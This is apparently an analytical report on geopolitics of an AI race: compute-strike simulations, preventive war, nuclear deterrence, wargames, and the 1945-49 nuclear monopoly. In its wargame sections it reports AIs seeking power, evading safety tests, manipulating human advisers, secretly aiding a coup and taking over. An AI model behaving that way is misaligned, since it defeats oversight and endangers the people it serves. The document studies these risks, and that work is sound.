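A simulation published in 2026 estimates how long destroying compute would delay superintelligence. It starts from the "effective compute" the defender needs, meaning the number and speed of its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. It takes hardware growth from a forecast of chip production and efficiency growth from the AI Futures Project's model of software progress. China starts with about 14% of the world's AI compute, which falls to 9% by the time of the attack as the United States restricts smuggling and remote access. The simulation varies how much compute the attacker destroys, whether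 it also hits the chip factories, whether it keeps attacking, and whether the defender puts its remaining chips into one project.

An attack that destroys 50 to 90% of a country's compute turns out to make surprisingly little difference. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that a country has 100 units of compute and that its total would double every year, because its suppliers deliver 100 new units in the next year, 200 in the following one and 400 in the one after that. An attack destroys 90 units but leaves the suppliers alone:

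| Years after the attack | Compute without the attack | Compute with the attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 110 | about 10 months |
| 2 | 400 | 310 | about 4 months |
| 3 | 800 | 710 | about 2 months |

An attack on data centers destroys only existing chips, and most of the chips the defender will use haven't been made yet. In the simulation, the longest delay from attacking the chip supply is nearly ten times the longest delay from attacking data centers. At most about a dozen factories make and package the most advanced chips, and destroying them would remove more than 90% of new supply for years. But attacking the factories works best early, before governments have much evidence that powerful AI is coming. By the time they have that evidence, the defender has probably installed most of the chips it needs.

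Attacking both the data centers and the factories remains useful for longer, although its greatest effect isn't much larger. No attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of more than three years, even in the most extreme case, which destroys 90% of the defender's compute and then 90% of whatever it adds each month. Overall, the simulation suggests a delay of very roughly one to five years.

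The defender can win back much of that time by taking over private compute. In the simulation, it gives 90% of the surviving chips to its leading project, which uses them only for AI research. If the leading company had started with a quarter of the country's chips and the attacker hit only the factories, the company would now have 3.6 times as many chips as before. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could therefore speed up American AI in the short run. The delays are also short because bombs can't undo algorithmic discoveries that researchers have already made.

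The simulation may underestimate the delay, because it assumes that the defender keeps building as planned. Private investors might not fund a billion-dollar data center that is likely to be bombed, and the government might be slow to replace their money. The simulation also counts only damage to compute and the factories that make it. Killing researchers or cutting off electricity could add to the delay, but would also make a wider war more likely.

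The results are particularly discouraging for China. It would have to hit more targets than the United States, at a greater distance and with armed forces less suited to the task. Destroying the Taiwanese factories would also hurt China, since it depends heavily on chips made there. The United States would probably strike back and leave China further behind. The rival's 0.30 in the worked case was based on an attack having a fair chance of stopping the leader for good. If an attack delays the leader by two years and makes a permanent enemy of a country that is still ahead, 0.30 is much too high. A rational Chinese government might then not attack, even if it expected to lose nearly everything. But if it believed that nothing could be worse than losing the race, it could still decide to attack for a two-year delay.

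### When leaders would really strike

RAND researchers consider preventive war less likely than the bargaining model might suggest. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

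The winner would then be attacking its rival, which reverses the usual picture. Powell's article suggests that even a country able to deter its rival may attack, because it may decide that paying for deterrence forever costs more than removing the threat once. A country with the only AGI might compare decades of inspections and defenses with a single attack on a rival that is still weak. It would also know what its own AI could do, whereas a rival that attacked earlier would be relying on a forecast. This makes an American offer harder for China to trust, since the most dangerous time could come after the United States has won.

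Mueller points out that for a preventive war to happen, leaders must want to stop the rival and conclude that an attack is worth the risk. Most writing about AI concentrates on the first condition. He adds that China's leaders may not even want to stop the United States. They might prefer to let the Americans do the difficult research, steal the results and put them to better use, in which case they would need the American labs intact. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

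If Chinese leaders did want to attack, the United States could try to dissuade them in three ways. It could protect its AI industry with hidden sites and spare capacity, but this is expensive and may achieve little if one weak point remains. It could threaten retaliation, which is believable after a large missile attack but less so after a mysterious fire or a corrupted training run. Or it could make China's future look better if it didn't attack. Mueller notes that Japan began a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling much the same about a decisive loss in the AI race. Possible reassurances include joint research and even deliberately leaving American data centers vulnerable, but he thinks China's existing suspicions would be hard to change.

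He also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. According to the newsletter Import AI, RAND's research points to a dilemma for experts. Convincing politicians that AI will transform the world may make a preventive attack more likely, but keeping quiet would leave governments unprepared for a technology that could be very dangerous.

### Winning without attacking anyone

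The leader might avoid this problem by growing so rich that nobody else matters. Tom Davidson makes the case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. Today's economies grow roughly exponentially, so two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots do all the work, an economy can spend its output on making more workers, and its growth rate may rise as it gets bigger. Davidson uses the equation

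Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start and k sets the pace. Under this rule, suppose that the leader starts with 60% of the world economy and everyone else has 40%. By the time the leader has grown tenfold, the others have grown only 2.5-fold, and the leader's share is 86%. By the time it has grown a hundredfold, they haven't quite tripled, and its share is 98%.

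The leader has to start with more than half of the world economy because the others can trade among themselves and grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter, but together with its allies it already has more than half. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a similar change would take the United States to about 70%.

Cutting off trade would hurt the leader at first because no country can make advanced chips by itself. Davidson thinks a leader might accept this. If output eventually doubled every year or faster, the leader would soon make up the loss. Threatening to cut off trade might also get it better terms.

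Davidson is much more worried that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Imitating is easier than inventing, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. American AI companies would also want to sell abroad. Davidson describes an American AI telling workers in a German factory how to build robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. The leader would have to block such sales even though they made it richer. He doubts that the United States would do this unless a small group seized power or a bloc of allies set out to outgrow authoritarian countries. He also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

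A country could also dominate economically by taking most of the resources in the solar system, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. But Davidson isn't sure that a country with 60% of the world economy could take 90% of those resources. If it got only 60%, space would preserve its lead without increasing it.

Davidson sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks that even a small country could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Growth also shifts power, so the commitment problem remains even if the leader breaks no rules. The leader's intentions may even be harder to judge, because factories that make robots for its industry can also make them for its army. On the other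 hand, growth has no obvious moment at which a rival would have to attack. And if the rival's nuclear weapons still worked, it could fall far behind economically without fearing an invasion.

### Whether a winner could disarm a nuclear rival

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI won't undo the effects of nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a country's safety depended on the size of its army and economy. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its regime can survive without a great power's protection because an invader would risk losing cities. If Fearon is right, a country with AGI could have an economy many times the size of China's and still be unable to overthrow the Chinese government by force.

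To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to destroy or disable submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Suppose that there are 100 targets and that each attack works 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

At 99.9% it is about 90%, which still leaves a one in ten chance of losing at least one city. The attacker couldn't be sure of these figures, because it could never rehearse the whole operation. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that no computer may be able to combine the data from so many sensors. The defender can also use decoys to make the task harder.

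Fearon thinks a perfect defense would be even harder to achieve. A country that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs, or hide weapons on the seabed. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, China could put its missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, where the ships and aircraft that hunt submarines couldn't reach them. It could protect its command systems from cyberattacks by disconnecting them from outside networks and relying on codes printed on paper.

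Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence could find the submarines and build far more interceptors than the rival has missiles. Fearon thinks people who reason this way can always invent another ability for the AI, which makes planning impossible. But the limits he describes may also depend on which abilities he assumes the AI has. An attack on 100 targets looks hopeless if each part fails one time in a hundred, but less so if the attacker has thousands of cheap drones for each target and an AI that can correct mistakes during the attack.

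Much depends on who can move faster. In *AI 2027*, the leading AI completes years of research in a month, while a human government needs many years to produce a new class of submarine. But Fearon stresses that even a brilliant weapon requires factories, training and thousands of small decisions, and the rival may notice the factories. The rival could also take some precautions quickly, such as dispersing its launchers or keeping more bombers in the air. Some precautions would be dangerous. If missiles needed no further orders after launch, the attacker couldn't interfere with them, but the rival couldn't call them back either.

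The worked case shows how much rides on the rival's opinion. Let u be the chance, in its view, that the leader will be able to disarm it. If its deterrent survives, it can keep 0.30 of the future, and if not, it keeps 0.02. Should the leader again offer everything today, peace is worth

0.1 + 0.9 × (0.30 − 0.28u)

to the rival. This falls below 0.30 only if u is above about 28%, even before the rival considers the cost of a nuclear war. A government that agrees with Fearon would therefore wait and strengthen its deterrent, while one that agrees with Aschenbrenner would think seriously about attacking. The leader could encourage the first view by not building weapons that threaten submarines and missiles, although a winner that means to impose its terms by force would want exactly those weapons.

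Fearon makes a large exception for an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He doesn't know what could stop it, though he considers mass persuasion on that scale fanciful. The coup in *AI 2027* requires something less extreme, because the Chinese government has already handed much of its security to an AI that secretly works against it. A deterrent is much less useful against a coup than against a foreign army, because the people in the streets are Chinese and the government's own AI may control what its leaders know about who is behind the coup.

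## What players do in exercises about an AI race

Powell and Fearon use theory to work out what a government should do when a rival is about to pull far ahead. Tabletop exercises put people in the government's place to see what they choose. Each player represents a government, a company or sometimes an AI. The players negotiate and announce their actions, and a referee decides the results and moves the scenario forward in time.

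### The exercises behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 of these exercises, and the AI Futures Project had run more than 30 by the time it wrote its *About Us* page. A game takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists. The game begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The project starts there because it considers this the last point where its forecast is anywhere close to robust.

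Most games end with superintelligence. Sometimes the governments pay so little attention that the leading company ends up in charge. The AI follows human intentions in some games and has its own goals in others. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war. The team doesn't report how many games ended in a deal, a war, an AI takeover or one country's dominance, so readers can't tell how often something like the slowdown ending happens.

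Even exact figures would leave the rate of world wars very uncertain. If "a few" means that 3 of 30 games ended in a world war, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 27%. That calculation treats the games as independent, although the same people designed them all.

One participant described the bargaining in two games in more detail. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the players expected a real one to be. It proposed an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. Without a deal, the United States would probably have won the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI. Almost any deal that gave China a share of the future was better for China than that. China made a counterproposal, but even Brazil, an economic partner, wouldn't support it for fear of opposing the United States.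 China then accepted the American deal. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

In the second game, China was the worried and competent government, and was determined to prevent both human extinction and American dominance. The other human players acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts to act. China wanted a pause too, but it had less compute and less influence, and it had nothing to offer an American side that didn't care much about the danger. The AIs won easily. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, though the game started only about nine months before superintelligence.

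These two games give some support to Aschenbrenner's claim that a China that expects to lose will negotiate. But the United States used its lead to get a pause before anyone had superintelligence, which is closer to *AI 2040*'s Plan A than to a winner's settlement. The commitment problem is also much easier in a game, because an American promise has to last only until the game ends. Whoever plays China never finds out what a superintelligent America would do with its power ten years later.

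A player also controlled the AIs, drawing their goals from a set that included aligned, misaligned and mixed ones. In the second game, the AI wanted power but respected some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mostly checked for blatant misbehavior, which this AI would have avoided. Everyone important soon had AI advisers, and the AIs used conflicts between humans to advance their own aims. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive.

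At one point in that game, conventional missiles destroyed data centers that held much of the world's compute. Taiwan then became even more important, because each month of its chip production was now larger relative to the compute that remained. The previous section's simulation of attacks on compute depends on the same effect, but in the game the effect also changed what the players wanted to fight over.

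### Winners who arrive together

*Intelligence Rising* is an older game about an AI race. It typically has four teams, which play governments such as China and the United States and technology companies such as Google or Baidu. Its developers have analyzed about 43 games for recurring storylines and strategies.

Teams that fall behind often don't accept it. Cyberwarfare is widespread, and most of it is espionage. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments that think they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI", and the game's developers say this concern has been rising. Companies usually end up racing each other. They tell governments how much they care about safety but often give it a low priority internally.

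The players therefore do roughly what the theory of preventive attack predicts, at least sometimes. The games provide less support for the idea of a single race winner. Several teams often reach radically transformative AI at the same time, so no team can dictate terms to everyone else.

The rules may partly explain this result. Designers choose how fast a team can develop AI and how easily it can steal from the others. They also have a reason to keep the race close, since the game would be dull for a team that was hopelessly behind after an hour. A close finish doesn't rule out a deal like the one in *AI 2027*, where the two AIs bargain because both are powerful, but it does make it harder for one side to get nearly everything.

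The developers also found cooperation to be a major challenge. They built the game both to explore possible futures and to warn players about catastrophic risks from AI, so it may well produce more disasters than a neutral game would.

### RAND's advisers to the president

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises study one government's decisions in much more detail. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours without preparing. They usually play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to do. In a second briefing, they learn how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and they make a new recommendation.

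Rich Girven of RAND reported that RAND had run 52 of these exercises, using nine scenarios, by about October 2025. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

*Two Moonshots*, which RAND ran six times, is the scenario closest to a race for AGI. American intelligence reports that China is about to spend $200 billion on a project to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already crossed what it considers the threshold for AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the players disagreed about how to respond. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage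 to reach an understanding with China.

Players who thought that getting AGI first would give a country an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This judgment also affected how seriously players considered steps that might destabilize relations with China. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether such an advantage would last. In the worked case in the previous section, the rival's decision to attack depended on how powerful it believed the leader would become. The players faced the same question from the leader's side and couldn't answer it either.

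In the *Robot Insurgency* scenario, which RAND ran four times in 2025, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who launched it. The players learn only in the second turn that uncontrolled AI agents did it and are now spreading through computer systems worldwide. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese action elsewhere, perhaps around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help quickly to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult. An American government that wrongly blamed China could therefore mobilize against the country whose help it needed most, and a misaligned AI would have good reason to encourage the mistake.

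The 50 players in the four *Robot Insurgency* exercises were well qualified for their roles. Seventeen were current or former US officials, including seven at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. But nobody played China, and the second briefing came from a scenario RAND had written in advance. The exercises ended with advice to the president, so they can show whether American officials would want to impose terms, but not whether China would accept them.

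RAND has published two sets of exercises about other crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 participants responded to a pandemic that began when someone accidentally released an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that international negotiations were too slow during the crisis, and that governments knew only what the developer chose to tell them. Both findings suggest that diplomats would struggle to negotiate a settlement in the last few months of a race.

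### An AI in the role of Beijing

In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried another way of representing China, with an AI agent playing the Chinese side. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the exercise, in which members of two House committees, from both parties, played the US side.

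The scenario is set in the summer of 2027. According to Defense One (2026), it resembles long-standing fears about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government. American officials say the group has spent years breaking into critical U.S. infrastructure, including systems the military would need to move troops overseas.

An agent like this can draw on far more Chinese material than most American players know. It also has no reason to go easy on the lawmakers or to make the game entertaining. But its training data comes from years when China was never about to lose everything to a superintelligent rival. The agent may therefore be good at imitating another hacking campaign like Volt Typhoon's but bad at predicting whether Xi Jinping would accept an American offer or bomb a data center.

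### What the games can and cannot test

Exercises are good at revealing things that a single author would miss. In the second AI Futures game, a power struggle inside an American AI company made it important who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions an AI receives before any task. The AIs gave these instructions priority over everything except principles such as human rights. Someone writing alone about a company takeover might have focused on shareholders or the police. Smith and colleagues similarly use exercises to discover which factors matter in a problem that nobody understands well yet.

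It is much harder to learn how likely an outcome is. The organizers have to decide in advance how often the AI will be misaligned, and this may largely determine how often AIs take over. Suppose that the AI is misaligned in 60% of games and takes over in two thirds of those, while aligned AIs never do. Then 40% of games end in an AI takeover. If the organizers halve the share of misaligned AIs, the figure falls to 20%, although the players are no better at controlling them. (These numbers are invented.)

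The referee's opinions matter just as much when one country tries to subdue another. The AI Futures Project believes that the leading country will by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage, and that the race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender. A referee who agrees will probably let a superintelligent United States find China's submarines, while one who agrees with Fearon will rule that enough of them survive to destroy American cities. The players can behave the same way under both referees and get opposite results, and they can't learn from the game which referee is right.

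Players also don't have to live with the war that follows when they order a missile strike, which might make attacks more common in exercises than they would be in reality. On the other hand, players who came because they worry about AI may be keener on a treaty than most politicians would be. It is hard to say which effect is stronger. Few players, if any, know from experience how China's leaders would debate such a decision among themselves.

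The exercises therefore support some parts of the *AI 2027* ending much better than others. Cyberattacks occurred in every AI Futures game and espionage was widespread in *Intelligence Rising*, so it is plausible that the two countries would hack each other during a race. The stolen model is part of the starting position, so it is no evidence that China would succeed in stealing one. The AI Futures team's summary of its games doesn't mention a secret treaty between AIs or a coup in China. Both may have happened in some games, but the team hasn't said which parts of the scenario came from the players and which it invented afterwards.

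Later games can't easily fill this gap, because many people who now sign up have presumably read *AI 2027* and know what it predicts. A more useful test would keep the same starting position but change the assumptions. The organizers could run ten games in which China's nuclear deterrent survives superintelligence and ten in which it doesn't, with former Chinese officials playing Beijing, and publish how often each set of games ended in a deal.

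## The American nuclear monopoly as a historical test

Players in an exercise know that nobody will die if they choose badly, but real leaders have held something like a winner's advantage at least once. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until the Soviet test of August 1949. Its monopoly lasted longer than the lead in most of the scenarios, and it ended without a settlement.

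### A small and secret arsenal

The official count of American bombs comes from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of American historical statistics, gives higher figures.

| Year | Energy Department | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
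| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

By either count, most of the growth came in the last two years. The arsenal was smallest early on, when the United States had the most time left to exploit its monopoly, and became large only in the year the monopoly ended.

Hardly anyone in Washington knew these numbers. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that had put the bombs under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" (reproduced in Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the period for lessons about AI, mentions a war plan of January 1946 that assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. President Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were.

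American officials also misjudged how long they would stay ahead. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime research, predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They were nearly right, but a later war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and doubted that the Soviet Union could get enough high-grade uranium.

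### The Baruch Plan

Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. By late 1945 he could see that it wasn't helping, and he turned to international control. His department asked a group of experts, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, for a plan. They proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. It would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

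Truman then gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, and Baruch made the plan tougher. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech of 14 June to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an authority that would own or manage all atomic activities that endangered world security, and inspect and license the rest. One of its first tasks would be a full survey of the world's uranium and thorium. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no great power could veto. Baruch wanted punishment to be fast because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year. He also said that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it", so the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

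Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty coming into force. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. Since only the United States had any stocks, it would have to disarm before knowing whether inspections worked.

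Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, saw the weakness of the American version. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Under the plan, it would have had to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Inspectors would also have learned where the Soviet facilities were, which would have helped anyone planning to bomb them.

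Baruch concentrated on the formal veto instead. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called his veto clause "unrealistic". Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson was among the critics who thought it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without a vote. On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan still needed Soviet agreement, which never came.

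Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed even with better diplomacy. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and wouldn't accept foreign inspectors. Many Americans wanted to keep theirs because the United States had too few soldiers to defend Europe. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

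Baruch offered more than Aschenbrenner would offer China in one respect, because the United States promised to eventually give up its atomic weapons, whereas the winner in Aschenbrenner's settlement keeps its superintelligence. Both offers have the same commitment problem, since the weaker side must give up its protection first and then trust the stronger side to keep its promises.

### Russell's ultimatum

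The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the monopoly to force the Soviet Union to accept international control. He expected a nuclear arms race to end in a war far worse than the Second World War, and thought only a world government with its own armed forces could prevent it. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 on which Russell proposed such pressure.

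*Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) traces how Russell's position shifted over those years, starting with a letter of 1 September 1945. In the letter, he imagined America making war on Russia to "establish a world empire by means of the atomic bomb". He thought only this could save the world, but said he "should not dream of advocating" it. On 20 October, in the magazine *Cavalcade*, he proposed a confederation that the Soviet Union would have to join. If it still refused after being given time to think, he argued, war would be justified, and "a *casus belli* would not be difficult to find."

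Russell put the threat most plainly on 3 December 1947, when he told the Royal Empire Society that a strong enough alliance could invite Russia to join and add, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was then "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". In an article of 6 March 1948, after a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he offered "no opinion" on whether it would. On 5 May he wrote privately to an American, Walter Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." He still favored the threat. *Record Detail for 85852*, an entry in BRACERS, the catalog of Russell's correspondence, quotes a letter in which he wrote, "Communism must be wiped out, and world government must be established."

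On 20 November 1948 Russell spoke at Westminster School in London. Asked about Britain's chances in another war, he said that if Soviet aggression continued, the alternatives were "war with Russia before she has the atomic bombs", a much more destructive war afterwards, or submission. Newspapers reported that he had called for immediate war, which he denied.

Scholars still disagree about what to call Russell's policy. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, says that Russell threatened war to prevent it and never advocated preventive war. Perkins calls the policy a conditional form of preventive war. He considers it much less objectionable when Russell expected the Soviet Union to give in, as Russell did in public until 1947, than in the letter to Marseille.

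Russell's optimism about Soviet compliance matters less to the argument than it seems. Let p be the chance that the Soviet Union gives in, c the deaths in a war now, r the chance of a later nuclear war without an ultimatum, and C the deaths in that later war. Counting only deaths, and supposing that a war now would end the danger, the ultimatum is better if

(1 − p)c < rC

Suppose, using invented figures, that a war now would kill 20 million people and a later one 200 million. If the Soviet Union is 90% likely to give in to an ultimatum, issuing one reduces expected deaths as long as r, the chance of a later war without it, is above 1%. If the Soviet Union is only 10% likely to give in, r has to be above 9%. But if a war now would be long and kill 100 million, r has to be above 45% at that same 10% likelihood. The argument for an ultimatum therefore depends heavily on a quick victory, which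 the American arsenal couldn't provide.

George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing the Soviet Union, opposed threats for a different reason. He warned that a public threat could leave Soviet leaders unable to yield without losing prestige, even if yielding was sensible. Blitz considers it a weakness that Russell never answered this objection. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, would have invited the Soviet Union and, if it refused, gone ahead without it while still allowing it to join later. His plan resembles Amodei's entente.

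Russell had suggested something similar in *Cavalcade*. He said the United States could keep its monopoly for the time being and protect any country that joined its alliance and agreed not to build atomic bombs. Perkins sees this as anticipating NATO, which twelve countries founded in April 1949. But the monopoly didn't hold even among allies, since Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and France tested one in 1960.

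### Why the United States didn't attack

Some Americans wanted to go further than Russell. The generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay argued for using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum to Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed by the United States. The political scientist James Burnham wanted to bring down the Soviet state by subversion first and use air strikes only if that failed, a sequence similar to the one the president in *AI 2027* hopes for. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly favored bombing without conditions, saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

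Truman never ordered an attack on the Soviet Union, and Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons. The American public was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home. The military had trouble assembling and delivering its few bombs, and planners didn't know where many of the targets were. Even a limited strike would probably have started a general war in which the Red Army occupied much of Europe for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate, in what they concede is a crude calculation, that millions of Soviet citizens would have died, along with hundreds of thousands or even millions of people in allied countries.

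Ignorance of Soviet progress also made American leaders less eager to attack. Officials who expected the monopoly to last into the 1950s saw no need to hurry, and Zaidi and Dafoe think reliable evidence of that progress might have led to serious plans for war. Proposals to make an AI race safer through openness therefore carry a risk, because a leader that sees exactly how fast its rival is catching up may become more willing to strike.

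The monopoly didn't make Stalin cautious everywhere, either. In June 1948 he cut the land routes to West Berlin, when the United States had about 50 atomic bombs and he had none. The Americans and British flew in food and fuel until he lifted the blockade in May 1949. American bombs may have discouraged him from going further, but they didn't stop him from starting the crisis.

Public support for preventive war grew only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy, rejected the idea in April 1950. In a passage Blitz quotes, it called preventive war "generally unacceptable to Americans" and said that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". It also argued that such a war would make it hard to create a satisfactory international order afterwards, particularly in Western Europe after a Soviet occupation. By this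 argument, a winner could defeat its rival and still fail to get a settlement that other countries would accept.

Burdette and Demelash expect a country to be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. This is only one case, and the reasons for American restraint may not apply to AI.

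### Where the analogy fails

Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying mainly on the outcome of a single episode, because one large shock could have changed it. They prefer to study how leaders formed beliefs and made decisions. They find that radical proposals can become official policy after a frightening invention, and that even hard-headed nationalists may support them, though often briefly or cynically. Secrecy distorts the debate, and governments mostly muddle through. The scenarios in which a committee or a president calmly chooses among strategies are therefore optimistic about how governments make decisions, unless good AI advice makes them more competent.

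The monopoly counts most directly against the assumption that a long lead is enough. The United States had a four-year lead but still wasn't a race winner, because the Soviet Union could refuse its terms. Unlike an atomic bomb, though, an AI that does research can help design better AI and so widen its developer's lead. Nuclear weapons also stop adding much to a country's power once it can survive an attack and retaliate, while Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which AI would stop adding to it.

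The size of the advantage matters more than how long it lasts. American planners couldn't find or destroy the Soviet program without a huge war. In *Situational Awareness* superintelligence can disarm a nuclear power, and in *AI 2027* it brings down a government almost without bloodshed. If either were possible, the winner of an AI race would lack Truman's main practical reason for restraint, and his failure to get a settlement would be weak evidence of what the winner could achieve. But this argument assumes the superiority that Fearon doubts. If the winner's AI were merely a powerful weapon, the years after 1945 would be a much better guide.

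The rival would also differ, in ways that partly offset each other. China already has nuclear weapons, which Stalin lacked when he refused the Baruch Plan, so it would be harder to coerce. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed the Soviet Union information from the American bomb project, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and separate uranium. A thief who copied a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it. However, Stalin correctly expected to catch up. A Chinese government that believed it could never catch up might accept terms that he refused, or might attack.

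History can't test the assumption about alignment, because a bomb has no goals. The United States fully controlled its weapons and still got no settlement, so an aligned AI wouldn't guarantee one. An AI that might escape control threatens its developer as well as rivals, whereas the bomb mainly threatened the countries without it. This shared danger could make an early treaty easier to reach than in 1946, if governments believe in it. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, while the risks of AI accidents can sound theoretical or fantastic. They also think nuclear developments are easier to verify than AI, since a country can observe a rival's bomb tests and missile deployments. In their view, the nuclear supply chain also seems easier to control without disrupting much industry.

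Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly on a dangerous technology. One example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than the authority Baruch had proposed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit strategic arms in 1972, when each could destroy the other. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that equal strength would have made a bargain easier in the 1940s as well, because neither side would have had to disarm while the other kept its advantage.

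## What measurements of 2026 systems say about lead and alignment

In 2026 the American lead in AI was probably between four and eight months, much shorter than the four-year nuclear monopoly. Researchers have also measured who owns the chips, how fast AI is improving and how well developers can monitor their own models. The systems they measured are far weaker than the ones that make deals in the scenarios, but the measurements help test each scenario's starting assumptions about the lead, the chips and the pace of research.

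### How far ahead the United States is

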